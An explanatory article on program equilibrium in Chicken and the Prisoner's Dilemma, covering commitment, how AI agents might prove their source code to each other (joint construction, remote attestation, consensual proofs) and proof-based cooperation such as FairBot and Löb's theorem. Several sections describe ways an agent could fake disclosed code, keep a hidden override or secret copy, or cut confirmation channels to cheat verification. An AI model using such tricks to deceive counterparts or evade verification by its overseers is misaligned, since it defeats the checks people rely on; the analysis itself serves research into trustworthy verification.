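# Mutual source-code disclosure and cooperation in games of Chicken

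## Chicken, commitment and programs as players

In mutual source-code disclosure, two agents show each other, before acting, the programs that will choose their actions. Game theorists have asked since the 1980s what such agents could achieve. Much of their work concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each does even better by cheating while the other cooperates. Programs that can read each other can sustain cooperation in this game even if the players meet only once. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Cooperation is harder to sustain here because a player can also use a readable program to commit to not swerving.

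### The game and its equilibria

In the version that game theorists use, each driver makes a single choice, Swerve or Straight, without seeing the other's choice. Each prefers to go Straight if the other Swerves, and to Swerve if the other goes Straight. If both go Straight they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. Biologists call the same game Hawk–Dove and study it as a contest between animals over a resource. Chicken has also been a common comparison for nuclear standoffs. The New York Review of Books, reviewing a book by the strategist Herman Kahn, compared the game to escalation, which Kahn defined as a “competition in risk-taking”.

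The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's number first. A higher number means an outcome that the player likes better.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing only its own. If both drivers Swerve, either could get 4 instead of 3 by going Straight. If both go Straight, either could get 1 instead of 0 by Swerving, so neither of these outcomes is an equilibrium. If one goes Straight and the other Swerves, the driver going Straight already has the highest payoff in the table, and the driver Swerving would get 0 instead of 1 by going Straight as well. Chicken therefore has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, with payoffs of 4,1 and 1,4. Each player prefers the one in which it goes Straight, and the payoffs don't determine which will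 be played.

In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomise. Let p be the probability that the other driver Swerves. Then Swerving earns 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p on average, and going Straight earns 4p. The two are equal when p = 1/2, so if each driver Swerves half the time, neither can gain by changing strategy. Each earns 2 on average, and they crash a quarter of the time. This is the only equilibrium in which both drivers use the same strategy, but they would each earn more if both Swerved (3) or if they tossed a coin to decide who goes Straight (2.5 on average).

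The two equilibria in which neither driver randomises depend only on the order of the payoffs, but the probabilities in the third depend on their sizes. If a crash were worth −98 instead of 0, each driver would choose Swerve 99 times in 100, and they would crash on average once in ten thousand games. The table uses a fairly mild crash, which keeps the arithmetic easy.

A driver's security value is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other driver does. Swerving guarantees 1, while going Straight guarantees only 0. Randomising does not help, because a driver who Swerves with probability q gets only q on average against an opponent who goes Straight. The security value is therefore 1. This is also the lowest payoff the opponent can force on a driver who responds sensibly, and the opponent can do so only by going Straight.

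### The contrast with the Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this second kind at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry credits Albert Tucker with the name and the story about prison sentences. The payoffs below come from *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022).

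| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Cooperate corresponds to Swerve and Defect to Straight, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken differ in only two payoffs. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while a driver who Swerves when the other goes Straight gets 1 in Chicken. Two defectors get 1 each, while two drivers who go Straight get 0 each.

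Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists three arguments for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, defecting secures the best guaranteed payoff, and defecting does better than cooperating whichever move the other player makes. Howard considers the third argument the most powerful. None of the three applies to going Straight in Chicken.

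The security value is 1 in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, but a player secures it by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and by Swerving in Chicken. This matters when a player wants to deter cheating by answering it in kind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the safe move also punishes the cheat, since defecting against a defector gives the punisher 1 instead of 0. In Chicken, the punisher has to go Straight against a player who is going Straight, and gets 0 instead of the 1 that Swerving would have given. The punishment is harsher than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the cheat ends up with 0 instead of 1, but it also lowers the punisher's own payoff. A driver who threatens to punish therefore has a credibility problem that a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not have.

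### Commitment

The standard illustration is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the oncoming car. That driver can no longer Swerve. The other driver now gets 1 for Swerving and 0 for going Straight, so the other driver Swerves and the first driver gets 4.

Throwing out the steering wheel is a commitment, a binding restriction on one's own later choice, which may depend on what the other player does. Giving up an option can help in Chicken because the other driver responds to what it sees. A hiker choosing a route gains nothing by burning the map, because the terrain doesn't change in response. The commitment works only if the other driver notices it in time, believes that the wheel cannot be put back, and still has a wheel of its own. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

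The economist Thomas Schelling made commitment central to the study of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). In one of his examples, two parachutists land in rough country and have to find each other. Each has a map and a radio but knows only their own position. If both radios worked, they would argue over where to meet, since neither wants the longer walk. But if one radio can send and not receive, its owner can announce a position, explain the fault and wait there. The other parachutist cannot negotiate and has to do all the walking. A parachutist who foresaw this might break their own receiver on purpose.

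A driver without a steering wheel cannot turn, whereas the parachutist with the broken radio can walk but cannot learn anything that would be a reason to walk. Ignorance can commit a player as firmly as a missing wheel if the other player knows about it.

Schelling tried something similar on a small informal sample. Two partners win prizes only if they write the same letter out of five, and each knows only their own prizes. One partner proposes R, which pays the proposer $5 and the other $2, and the organiser then forbids any further talk. Eight of the nine people who received this proposal wrote R, although matching on L would have paid them $5. Nine questionnaires are weak evidence, but like the parachutist case, they suggest that the disadvantaged side tends to go along when there is only one proposal and nobody can reply to it.

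These cases reflect a general difficulty in bargaining. There is usually a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Schelling points out that either side could therefore have done better by insisting on better terms, but neither has a good basis for insisting, because the other suspects that it would concede rather than lose the deal. A commitment supplies that basis. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that the idea struck him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, though not the book itself. In his words, “the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself”.

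Threats and promises alone are not commitments. “If you go Straight, so will I” is a threat, and carrying it out would give the driver who made it 0 instead of 1. “If you Swerve, I will too” is a promise, and keeping it would give that driver 3 instead of 4. The other driver knows these payoffs and so has reason to doubt both statements. A commitment removes that doubt because the driver who makes it can no longer choose to back out. *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (Slantchev, 2005) explains credible commitment as the ability to make credible promises and threats.

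A bluff is a false claim to have made a commitment. For example, a driver might throw a spare steering wheel out of the window and keep the real one. If the other driver believes the bluff, it works as well as a real commitment, so a sensible opponent may refuse to believe either.

Suppose a driver could bind itself to both the threat and the promise, Swerving if the other Swerves and going Straight if the other goes Straight. The other driver would then get 3 by Swerving and 0 by going Straight, so it would Swerve. Both would get 3, which no equilibrium of the original game gives them. But the drivers move at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's move, and if both wait to see the other's move, neither ever moves. A driver could, at least in principle, respond to the other's *way of deciding* if that were written down and open to inspection.

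### Programs as players

A program game makes this possible. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program and then outputs a move. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds the idea on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a list of instructions for a machine and a file that other programs can read and compare with other files. A program's output can therefore depend on the text of the other player's program. Tennenholtz presents this as a precise meaning for sentences such as "I will cooperate if you will cooperate".

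In such a game, a designer chooses a program, and the program chooses a move. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe the designers as playing a higher-level game above the one their programs play. The payoffs belong to the designers. A program in this model has no preferences and only produces an output from the text it reads. Designers cannot intervene after submitting their programs, so submitting a program is a commitment, and that commitment can depend on the other program in any way the designer can write down.

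A(B) denotes the move that program A makes after reading program B. If the designers submit A and B, the programs play A(B) and B(A), and each designer receives the payoff in the table for those moves. The pair A, B is a program equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which people choose programs, meaning that neither designer would gain by changing only their own program. This definition requires every program to reach a decision. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a programming language without loops, and Oesterheld mentions the alternative of assigning a default move to any program that never finishes.

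If the only programs available were "always Swerve" and "always go Straight", the designers would be playing ordinary Chicken. Programs that base their move on the other program's source code add rows and columns to the payoff table, and some of the new cells may be equilibria that ordinary Chicken lacks. The outcomes in those cells can be hard to work out. Critch and colleagues show that even the result of a single game between two fully specified programs can be counterintuitive, and they argue that it makes little sense to describe designers as being in equilibrium if they cannot foresee what their own programs will do.

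Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer say in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the model can describe, among other things, AI agents, institutions that are transparent to one another, and commitments in general. Critch and colleagues give the example of a company that reads another company's bylaws before dealing with it, which is roughly like a program reading another program's source code.

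### Where the idea came from

Several people arrived at the program game independently. R. Preston McAfee described a version in an unpublished article of 1984. Howard reached the same result and learned of McAfee's article only when his own was about to go to print. He had started from a suggestion by the economist Ken Binmore to study players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads (a Gödel number encodes the whole text of a program as a single integer). Binmore did not expect cooperation to follow. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that his analysis rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

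Game theory usually assumes that players know each other to be rational. Howard objected that this is unclear until somebody defines "rational", so he assumed instead that players know each other's algorithms. McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz each showed that a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can sustain cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz also introduced the name "program equilibrium" and extended the result to other games.

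In a 2009 online discussion of Schelling's book, one participant described how an AI could use source-code disclosure to gain an advantage over another AI. Suppose the first AI can prove its code to the second, and the second cannot credibly deny having received the proof. The first should then rewrite itself to accept only an agreement tilted in its favour, and prove that it has done so. If it does this first, the second AI has no choice but to accept. Another participant replied that this argument assumes an opponent that follows causal decision theory (the view that one should choose the act with the best effects) and so gives way to whatever is already fixed. Two selfish agents of that kind, both able to commit in advance, would generally end up sabotaging each other.

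In Chicken, the rewritten AI corresponds to StraightBot, the program that goes Straight whatever it reads. Submitting StraightBot is like throwing the steering wheel out of the window, except that the other side can verify the commitment. A designer who knows that the other program is StraightBot can do no better than submit a program that Swerves, and get 1. If both designers submit StraightBot, each gets 0. But reading code also makes it possible to commit to "Swerve if you Swerve", which no driver could do, and so to sustain the payoff of 3 each that ordinary Chicken cannot. This leaves open whether reading code makes Chicken safe or only moves the contest to the choice of program.

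## How an agent could prove its source code

In a program game, each program receives the other's true source code. Outside the model, somebody has to verify that code, because a designer can gain by lying. Suppose a designer installs StraightBot but sends the other side a file with the rule "Swerve if you Swerve, go Straight if you go Straight". If the other designer believes the file, they submit a program that Swerves. The liar gets 4, while a designer who really used that rule would get 3.

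The person who opened the online discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code* understood that one AI could send another a link to a code repository, but asked what would convince the receiver that the sender is running that code now and will still be running it later. A participant called Max H answered that the code a machine executes is a fact about the world like any other, so an observer can investigate it. The observer might attach a debugger to the other agent's processor, copy the contents of its memory, reconstruct the program and prove how it will behave. Max H conceded that this is unrealistic on the hardware that AI developers typically use.

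Even after a successful inspection of one machine, the receiver in a game of Chicken would still need to know that the program controls the steering, that no second computer can override it, and that the sender cannot replace it before the cars meet. More generally, the code has to control the sender's moves and the resources at stake in them.

Verifying another agent's source code takes resources. In *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2009), the computer scientist Wei Dai points out that cooperation is impossible if verification uses up more than cooperation is worth. With the payoffs used here, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma raises each player from 1 to 3, so neither would give up more than 2 for proof. In Chicken, two drivers who would otherwise randomise already get 2 each on average, so each gains only 1 if both Swerve.

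One of Dai's readers suggested that a public record of past games could replace source code. For example, an opponent might have played many one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both players defected 87% of the time, both cooperated 12% of the time, and one exploited the other only 1% of the time. Such an opponent seems to cooperate with those who cooperate, so cooperating looks sensible. Dai replied that the record doesn't show why the opponent cooperated. The opponent may only have wanted a good reputation, in which case it would defect in a game whose result will stay secret.

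### Freeman's proposal

Dai had earlier asked on the SL4 mailing list how superintelligences could prove their source code to each other. Tim Freeman answered with a procedure in which agent A proves its code to agent B by letting a new machine take its place:

1. A states the source code, S, that its replacement will run.
2. A and B set up a manufacturing process that both of them can monitor.
3. They build the replacement, A′, and both check during construction that it will run S.
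4. A shuts down and gives all its resources to A′.

B only has to watch the new machine, A′, being assembled. It doesn't have to examine A, which may contain hidden parts that B would miss. Shutting A down removes the old decision-maker, and transferring its resources to A′ means that B will face an agent running S. In Chicken, those resources include the car. If A built A′ but kept the car, B would learn nothing about how the car would move.

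For mutual disclosure, B has to go through the same procedure, and one agent has to go first. That agent could lose out if the other then refused. One remedy is to write S so that A′ behaves exactly as A would have until B has also completed the procedure, and only then follows the new agreement.

A could still cheat by keeping a second copy of itself running or by secretly building another successor. A participant in *How could AIs see each other's source code* argued that joint construction therefore leaves the original problem of trust in place. Another replied that the location matters, because an agent that admits an inspector to its own premises controls the surroundings and has a reason to deceive, while on neutral ground neither side controls much or exposes much to espionage. This is a good answer to the worry that A might tamper with A′, but B still needs independent knowledge of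 what A owns to establish that A has nothing hidden elsewhere.

Dai thought the procedure would take so many resources that even superintelligences might reserve it for high stakes. A reader pointed out that agents would have to repeat the full procedure only if they rebuilt themselves for every new partner. Machines with remote attestation, which lets a computer prove to a distant party what software it has loaded, might achieve the same thing with fewer resources. The reader's example was RPOW, a system by the cryptographer Hal Finney. Finney then joined the discussion and said he was interested in such hardware partly as a prototype for the problems that will arise once agents can prove aspects of their source code to one another.

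### Proof with and without the receiver's consent

Freeman's procedure needs B's help, since B has to attend the construction. In another 2009 discussion, Dai argued that a proof process can encourage or discourage bullying depending on whether it needs the other agent's help. He defined two kinds of process by imagining a trustworthy device for each.

In a unilateral process, only the prover enters a text. The device forwards it to the receiver with a 1 if the text is the prover's source code and a 0 if it is not. The receiver cannot credibly deny having received the proof.

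In a consensual process, the prover and the receiver each enter a text. The device sends a 1 to both if the two texts are identical and match the prover's source code. Otherwise it sends both a 0.

A designer may want to install StraightBot to make the other side give way. With the unilateral device, the other designer receives the proof and submits a program that Swerves, so the bully gets 4. With the consensual device, the other designer can enter a blank text. Both sides then receive a 0, and the bully can only claim to have installed StraightBot, which anybody could claim.

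Suppose the other designer ignores such claims and randomises as in ordinary Chicken, Swerving half the time. StraightBot then gets 2 on average, no more than the bully would have got by randomising too. But if StraightBot really is in the other car, the designer who refuses the proof gets 0.5 on average, whereas accepting it and Swerving would have given 1. Refusal can deter the bully only if the bully expects it before deciding what to install.

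Dai made this distinction in response to Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote under the name cousin_it. Slepnev had proposed an algorithm that would let players who know each other's source code turn any game into a cooperative one. Dai argued that the algorithm works only if a consensual proof process exists and a unilateral one does not. Even a good protocol cannot guarantee the second condition, because a player can give a unilateral proof without the other's consent, just as a driver in Chicken can throw out the steering wheel in full view of the other driver.

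Another participant in the discussion observed that an agent may convince others that it uses a decision theory that allows commitments without convincing them that it has made a particular commitment. Such an agent commits itself only when it benefits from doing so, which usually requires that the other side can tell it has committed.

### The missing confirmation

Slepnev found a weakness in the consensual device as well. One party can cheat by being "out of town" when the 1 arrives. Cooperation depends on common knowledge that the proof succeeded, meaning that both sides know it, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

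Suppose two programs each Swerve if they have received confirmation of the other's code and otherwise go Straight. If both receive it, both Swerve and each designer gets 3. If A's designer stops the confirmation from reaching program A, program B still receives confirmation and Swerves, A goes Straight, and A's designer gets 4. Program A's code is exactly what B's designer was promised. A's designer has cheated by withholding information from the program, much as Schelling's parachutist gained from a radio that could not receive.

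In Slepnev's example, a player plants a bug in the tournament software. The bug slightly garbles every text sent to that player's program. The player submits an ordinary cooperative program, which the opponent's program reads correctly and cooperates with. But the player's program receives a garbled text, fails to recognise a partner and plays to win.

Dai first suggested that B could ask A whether it had registered B as a cooperator, since A's known code would include a rule to answer honestly. Slepnev replied that A's designer would then have a reason to be unavailable for that exchange too. The same problem can arise with each further confirmation, since someone may want to miss that message as well.

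He compared this with the two generals problem, in which two allied armies can win only if they attack together, and their messengers have to cross enemy territory. A general who proposes an hour needs to know that the proposal arrived, and the general who confirms it needs to know that the confirmation arrived. No finite number of messages is enough. Suppose some shortest exchange did suffice. The sender of its last message would attack without knowing whether that message got through, so the receiver must be ready to attack without it too. The last message would then be unnecessary, so the exchange could not have been the shortest. The generals share a goal and have to worry only about messages lost by accident, but in Chicken a designer may choose which message to lose.

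Dai's answer gave up certainty and made it hard to guess when to cheat. Programs A and B take turns sending random bits, starting with A. At no point may a program have sent over one more 1 than it has received, so it sends a 0 whenever a 1 would break that limit. If a program receives N 1s before a deadline, it treats the other as a cooperator and, in Chicken, Swerves. Otherwise, it treats the other as a defector and goes Straight.

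The limit keeps the two counts within one of each other. To cheat, A's designer has to cut the channel after B has received its Nth message but before A has received its own Nth message. The designer cannot read the messages, so has to guess when to cut the channel.

With N = 1, the designer gets an average of 2 by cutting the channel after A's first message, compared with 3 by leaving it alone. Half the time, the message is a 1, so B Swerves, A goes Straight, and the designer gets 4. The other half, it is a 0, so neither program has received a 1 and they crash, which gives the designer 0.

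If N = 2, and 0 and 1 are equally likely whenever the limit allows both, the designer's chance of success is highest right after A's fourth message. Cutting the channel at that point has the following possible results.

| State of the exchange | Probability | Payoff to A's designer |
|---|---|---|
| Only B has received two ones | 29/128 | 4 |
| Neither has received two ones | 45/128 | 0 |
| Both have received two ones | 42/128 | 3 |
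| Only A has received two ones | 12/128 | 1 |

The chance of success has fallen from 50% to about 23%, and the average payoff is just under 2. As N grows, the best chance of success approaches zero.

Cheating can be worthwhile even when it is unlikely to succeed, because a late cut is also less risky. By then both programs have probably received their ones, in which case the cut does nothing. With N = 1, cutting after A's third message gives an average payoff of about 2.94 under the standard payoffs, slightly less than 3. If going Straight against a driver who Swerves had a payoff of 5 instead of 4, the same cut would average about 3.16 and be worth trying. A larger N shrinks any such gain towards zero but may not eliminate it.

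The protocol also assumes that, although either side may block the channel, neither can read, insert, selectively delete or reorder messages. This has to hold for a designer's own program too, since a designer who could see how many ones A had received, or predict A's random bits, would know when to cut the channel. Both sides must also already know that the programs follow the protocol. Dai offered the protocol as a proof of concept and noted that two agents who build one joint machine seem to avoid the problem.

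### Faked code, unreadable networks and secrets

Many people who discuss code disclosure doubt that it could work between capable adversaries, partly because any code can be faked and a more capable agent will be better at faking it. In *How could AIs see each other's source code*, Max H compared the situation to airport security. A traveller can get through by evading the checks or by carrying nothing forbidden. The people who design the checks don't have to be cleverer than the traveller, as long as smuggling takes more effort than it is worth.

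The participant Max H was answering pointed out that the comparison fails because airport staff know roughly what they are looking for, and a smuggler who fails goes to jail. An agent that wrongly trusts a hostile opponent may be destroyed, and it has no list of the tricks the opponent might use. In reply, Max H limited the airport argument to agents of similar ability who both stand to gain from a deal, where it is stronger.

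Even a truthful copy of a neural network may be unreadable. The code that runs the network can be short, but its behaviour depends on weights, which may number in the billions and which nobody can read as a list of rules. One sceptic compared AIs reading each other's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. Without better methods of interpretation, an agent might have to simulate the other in full to learn how it will act. That would require far more computing power than the other has, and a way to keep the simulated agent contained.

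Disclosure can also reveal too much. *Agenda*, a research proposal on trade between developers and partly misaligned AIs, describes how an AI might have to reveal its capabilities, plans or misalignment to reach a fair deal, while the developers might have to reveal their security measures. Either side could then leave the negotiation and use what it had learned.

One proposal addresses two problems, that agents may be unreadable and that disclosure may expose their secrets. The principals (the agents whose interests are at stake) stay private, and each writes a separate negotiating program. They submit these programs to an arena, a closed environment in which the programs can examine each other, and the arena releases only the verdict. Each principal has a reason to submit a program that is easy to analyse, since the other program has to analyse it before the two can agree. Humans could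 also take part, because nobody has to read the principal's mind. *Agenda* suggests a similar "negotiation box", in which a trusted AI delegate represents each side.

A critic of the arena asked why anybody would obey the verdict. A principal could submit a negotiator that knows nothing of the principal's true goals, have it extract every possible concession, and then ignore whatever it had promised in return. A defender of the proposal replied that a negotiation nobody expects to honour is pointless under any protocol, and that enforcement is a separate question. That is a fair defence of the arena, but it omits the step in Freeman's procedure where the old agent hands over its resources. In Chicken, a verdict that both players Swerve achieves little unless the arena also controls both cars.

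### What attestation covers

Remote attestation is the existing technology closest to a proof of source code. A typical design uses a chip with a secret key that the rest of the computer cannot read. The chip computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software the computer loads. It then uses the key to sign the hash together with a fresh random number from the verifier, so nobody can reuse an old signature. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with that of a file it has already examined.

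A valid signature shows that a chip with a genuine key measured this software on this machine. The verifier must still trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. If the hash covers the program that runs a neural network but not the weights, the owner can change the weights without changing the hash. A hash of the weights identifies the model, but the verifier cannot tell from the hash how the model will behave.

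One agent can check another's hardware without a secret key by timing a program that runs on it. Suppose Alice knows Carol's processor in detail and writes a program that takes 10 seconds on it. The program produces a secret that Carol's machine must use in its reply. If the reply arrives after 10.5 seconds, and the fastest known simulation of the processor would need 20, Carol probably ran the program on the real hardware. She might still be using altered chips or a faster simulation that Alice does not know about.

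A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a given program produced a given output, without revealing the program's private data. It does not show that the inputs were genuine or that anybody acted on the output. It is also slow. One estimate for systems that can run any program is a slowdown of about 10,000 times, though specialised hardware might reduce this.

Much of the recent work concerns agreements between states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses mutual verification of hardware and code along with the physical enclosures that secure AI hardware. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports a demonstration of mutually inspected code by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. It argues that code has one advantage over human inspectors, who remember what they see at a weapons site, because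 the parties can check every byte of a program and design it to keep or transmit only what the job requires.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system along these lines that operators could fit to existing AI hardware. It would disclose only information the parties had agreed on in advance, and confidential data would never leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form. In the forum discussion, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a reader objected that such a scheme governs only enrolled computers, and that owners will move serious work elsewhere if monitoring makes those computers slow and expensive.

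The same limit applies to two agents. PaulK, another participant in *How could AIs see each other's source code*, proposed that each side let the other check its computing logs against its declared code and its visible behaviour. He noted that this can confirm that certain code is running but cannot rule out that other code is running too. To rule that out, the verifier has to know how much computing power the other side has. If an agent has 100 units and the declared program needs 60, the verifier could demand answers to puzzles that use up the other 40. An objector replied that the agent might solve the puzzles with a faster method and keep some of its computing power free. PaulK suggested standardised hardware as a partial remedy. He expected the approach to suit mainly short negotiations or very unequal parties, since an agent with no spare capacity is vulnerable.

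Formal proofs about a program depend on the software that checks them, and that software can be faulty. Tristan Stérin used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to search for faults in proof checkers and found seven ways to make one of them, Rocq, accept a proof of a false theorem. Running a proof through several independently written checkers reduces this risk.

How much remaining doubt matters depends on the game. Suppose program A answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, or in Chicken, Swerve with Swerve and Straight with Straight. B's designer assigns probability c to this program really controlling A's moves, and expects that if it doesn't, A will defect or go Straight whatever B does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns B's designer 3c on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better only if c is above one third. In Chicken, Swerving earns 3c + 1(1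 − c) = 1 + 2c on average and going Straight earns 0, so Swerving is better however small c is. An agent with a hidden override can therefore get 4 in Chicken even if its opponent strongly suspects the override, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the same suspicion would lead the opponent to defect.

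## How programs that read each other reach cooperation

Even if both designers trust the code they receive, they still have to write programs that make good use of it. CooperateBot, which cooperates whatever it reads, gets 0 against a defector. DefectBot, which always defects, gives the other designer no reason to cooperate. A program can sustain cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma only if its move depends on the other program. It can compare the other's text with its own, search for a proof that the other will cooperate, or run the other program and copy its move.

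### Matching text

The simplest such program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz each described it, and LaVictoire and colleagues call it CliqueBot.

```
CliqueBot(other):
    if other is identical to my source code:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

Two CliqueBots cooperate, so each designer gets 3. If one designer submits any other program, even one that cooperates, the other designer's CliqueBot defects, and the designer who switched gets at most 1. Neither designer can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

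The words "my source code" hide a difficulty. If the designer pastes a copy of the program into the program, the program becomes longer and the copy is out of date. Pasting in the longer version only repeats the problem. The solution, known as quining, is to store a template of the program with a gap in it, and to rebuild the full text by putting a quoted copy of the template into the gap. The trick also works in English:

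> Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it writes out the instruction itself. CliqueBot reproduces its own text in this way, then compares it with the text it received. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 guarantees that ordinary programming languages allow this. Alternatively, the organisers of a game can give each program its own text, as Cooper and colleagues assume.

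CliqueBot is fragile because it compares the programs' text and ignores their behaviour. If one designer adds a comment such as "version 2", which has no effect on what the program does, the two texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each designer gets 1. Howard wrote his version in the programming language BASIC, while McAfee wrote his as a formula of mathematical logic, so their programs would have defected against each other.

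A designer could give the program a list of acceptable partners, but would then have to anticipate every program worth cooperating with. LaVictoire and colleagues expect a population of such programs to split into cliques that defect against one another.

### Proving that the other will cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, even if the two programs' code differs.

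```
FairBot(other):
    for every text of at most k characters:
        if the text is a proof that other(FairBot) = Cooperate:
            return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

A formal proof is a text that a computer can check line by line against fixed rules. FairBot can use the rules of Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms are enough to reason about programs, because a number can encode a program's text and arithmetic can describe each step the program takes when it runs.

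If k is large enough, FairBot finds a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates, and cooperates too. Against DefectBot it finds no proof and defects. The size of k matters even in such easy cases. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. It cooperates with DefectBot when the limit is 10 characters, because no proof is that short. It finds a proof and defects when the limit is a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages.

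When two FairBots meet, both cooperate if k is large enough. This outcome is harder to predict because each cooperates only if it proves that the other will, so it seems that each has to wait for the other and that both searches will fail. When Critch and colleagues put a question of this kind to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% expected defection after five minutes of discussion.

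The reason is a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ P for "the system can prove P", and □P for the sentence "there is a proof of P", which the system can itself express in arithmetic. Löb's theorem is then:

> If ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

In words, if a system can prove that P is true provided P has a proof, then it can prove P.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates how odd Löb's theorem is with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If a proof system could prove the seemingly harmless statement "if this system can prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", it could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false. A sound system, which proves only true statements, therefore cannot in general prove that its own proofs are reliable.

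The conditional holds for FairBots because of how their designers wrote them. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". For now, suppose proofs can be any length.

1. FairBot 1 cooperates if B has a proof, so □B → A. In the same way, □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
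3. Putting these together, □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. The system can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself by reading the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove A ∧ B.

Each FairBot finds its proof, and both cooperate. Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft of 2012.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows how the programs avoid waiting for each other forever. Let C stand for "both FairBots cooperate". Logicians can use a trick much like quining to construct a sentence Ψ that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then C".

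1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove □Ψ. From Ψ and □Ψ it can derive C. Therefore □Ψ → □C.
2. The programs' code gives □C → C. Therefore □Ψ → C.
3. The statement □Ψ → C is just what Ψ amounts to, so the system has now proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, □Ψ is true, and step 2 gives C.

Ψ refers to itself in a single step, and the proof is finite. The argument does not need an endless chain in which one program proves that the other proves that the first proves something.

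Two FairBots form an equilibrium because no opponent can exploit a FairBot whose proof system is sound. If a designer switches to a program that defects, FairBot cannot prove that the program cooperates, so FairBot defects too and the designer gets 1. If the designer switches to a program that cooperates, the designer gets at most 3, the same payoff as with two FairBots.

A program can't exploit a FairBot by defecting at the last moment. Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their moves at the same time. When FairBot 1 chooses to cooperate, FairBot 2 has not yet printed anything, and its output has no causal effect on FairBot 1. But FairBot 1 has already proved that FairBot 2 will cooperate. If FairBot 2 were a program that defected at the last moment, no such proof would exist, and FairBot 1 would have defected too.

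Rewording is much less of a problem for FairBot than for CliqueBot. Two FairBots can cooperate even if their designers used different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs in different formal systems. However, FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, so FairBot's designer gets 3 instead of the 4 that defecting would give.

LaVictoire and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, but to prove this, PrudentBot must show that FairBot will not find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. This depends on Peano Arithmetic being free of contradictions, which Peano Arithmetic cannot prove about itself, so PrudentBot runs the extra test in a slightly stronger system. PrudentBot cooperates with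 FairBot and with copies of itself.

### Proofs of limited length

LaVictoire and colleagues proved their results for idealised programs that can find out whether a proof of any length exists, which no real computer can do. They expected the results to carry over to programs that search for proofs only up to a limit, and Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that such programs can use.

Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about programs with search limit k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". In simplified form, Critch's theorem is:

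> If ⊢ for all k, □ₖp(k) → p(k), then there is a threshold K such that ⊢ for all k > K, p(k).

FairBots meet the condition because they search for a proof of at most k characters. They therefore cooperate once k exceeds the threshold.

A larger limit k helps because the proof has to include k but doesn't have to list all the texts that the programs might search. One trillion takes only 13 digits to write. The length of the proof grows roughly with the number of digits in k, while the space available for it grows with k itself, so the proof fits once k is large enough.

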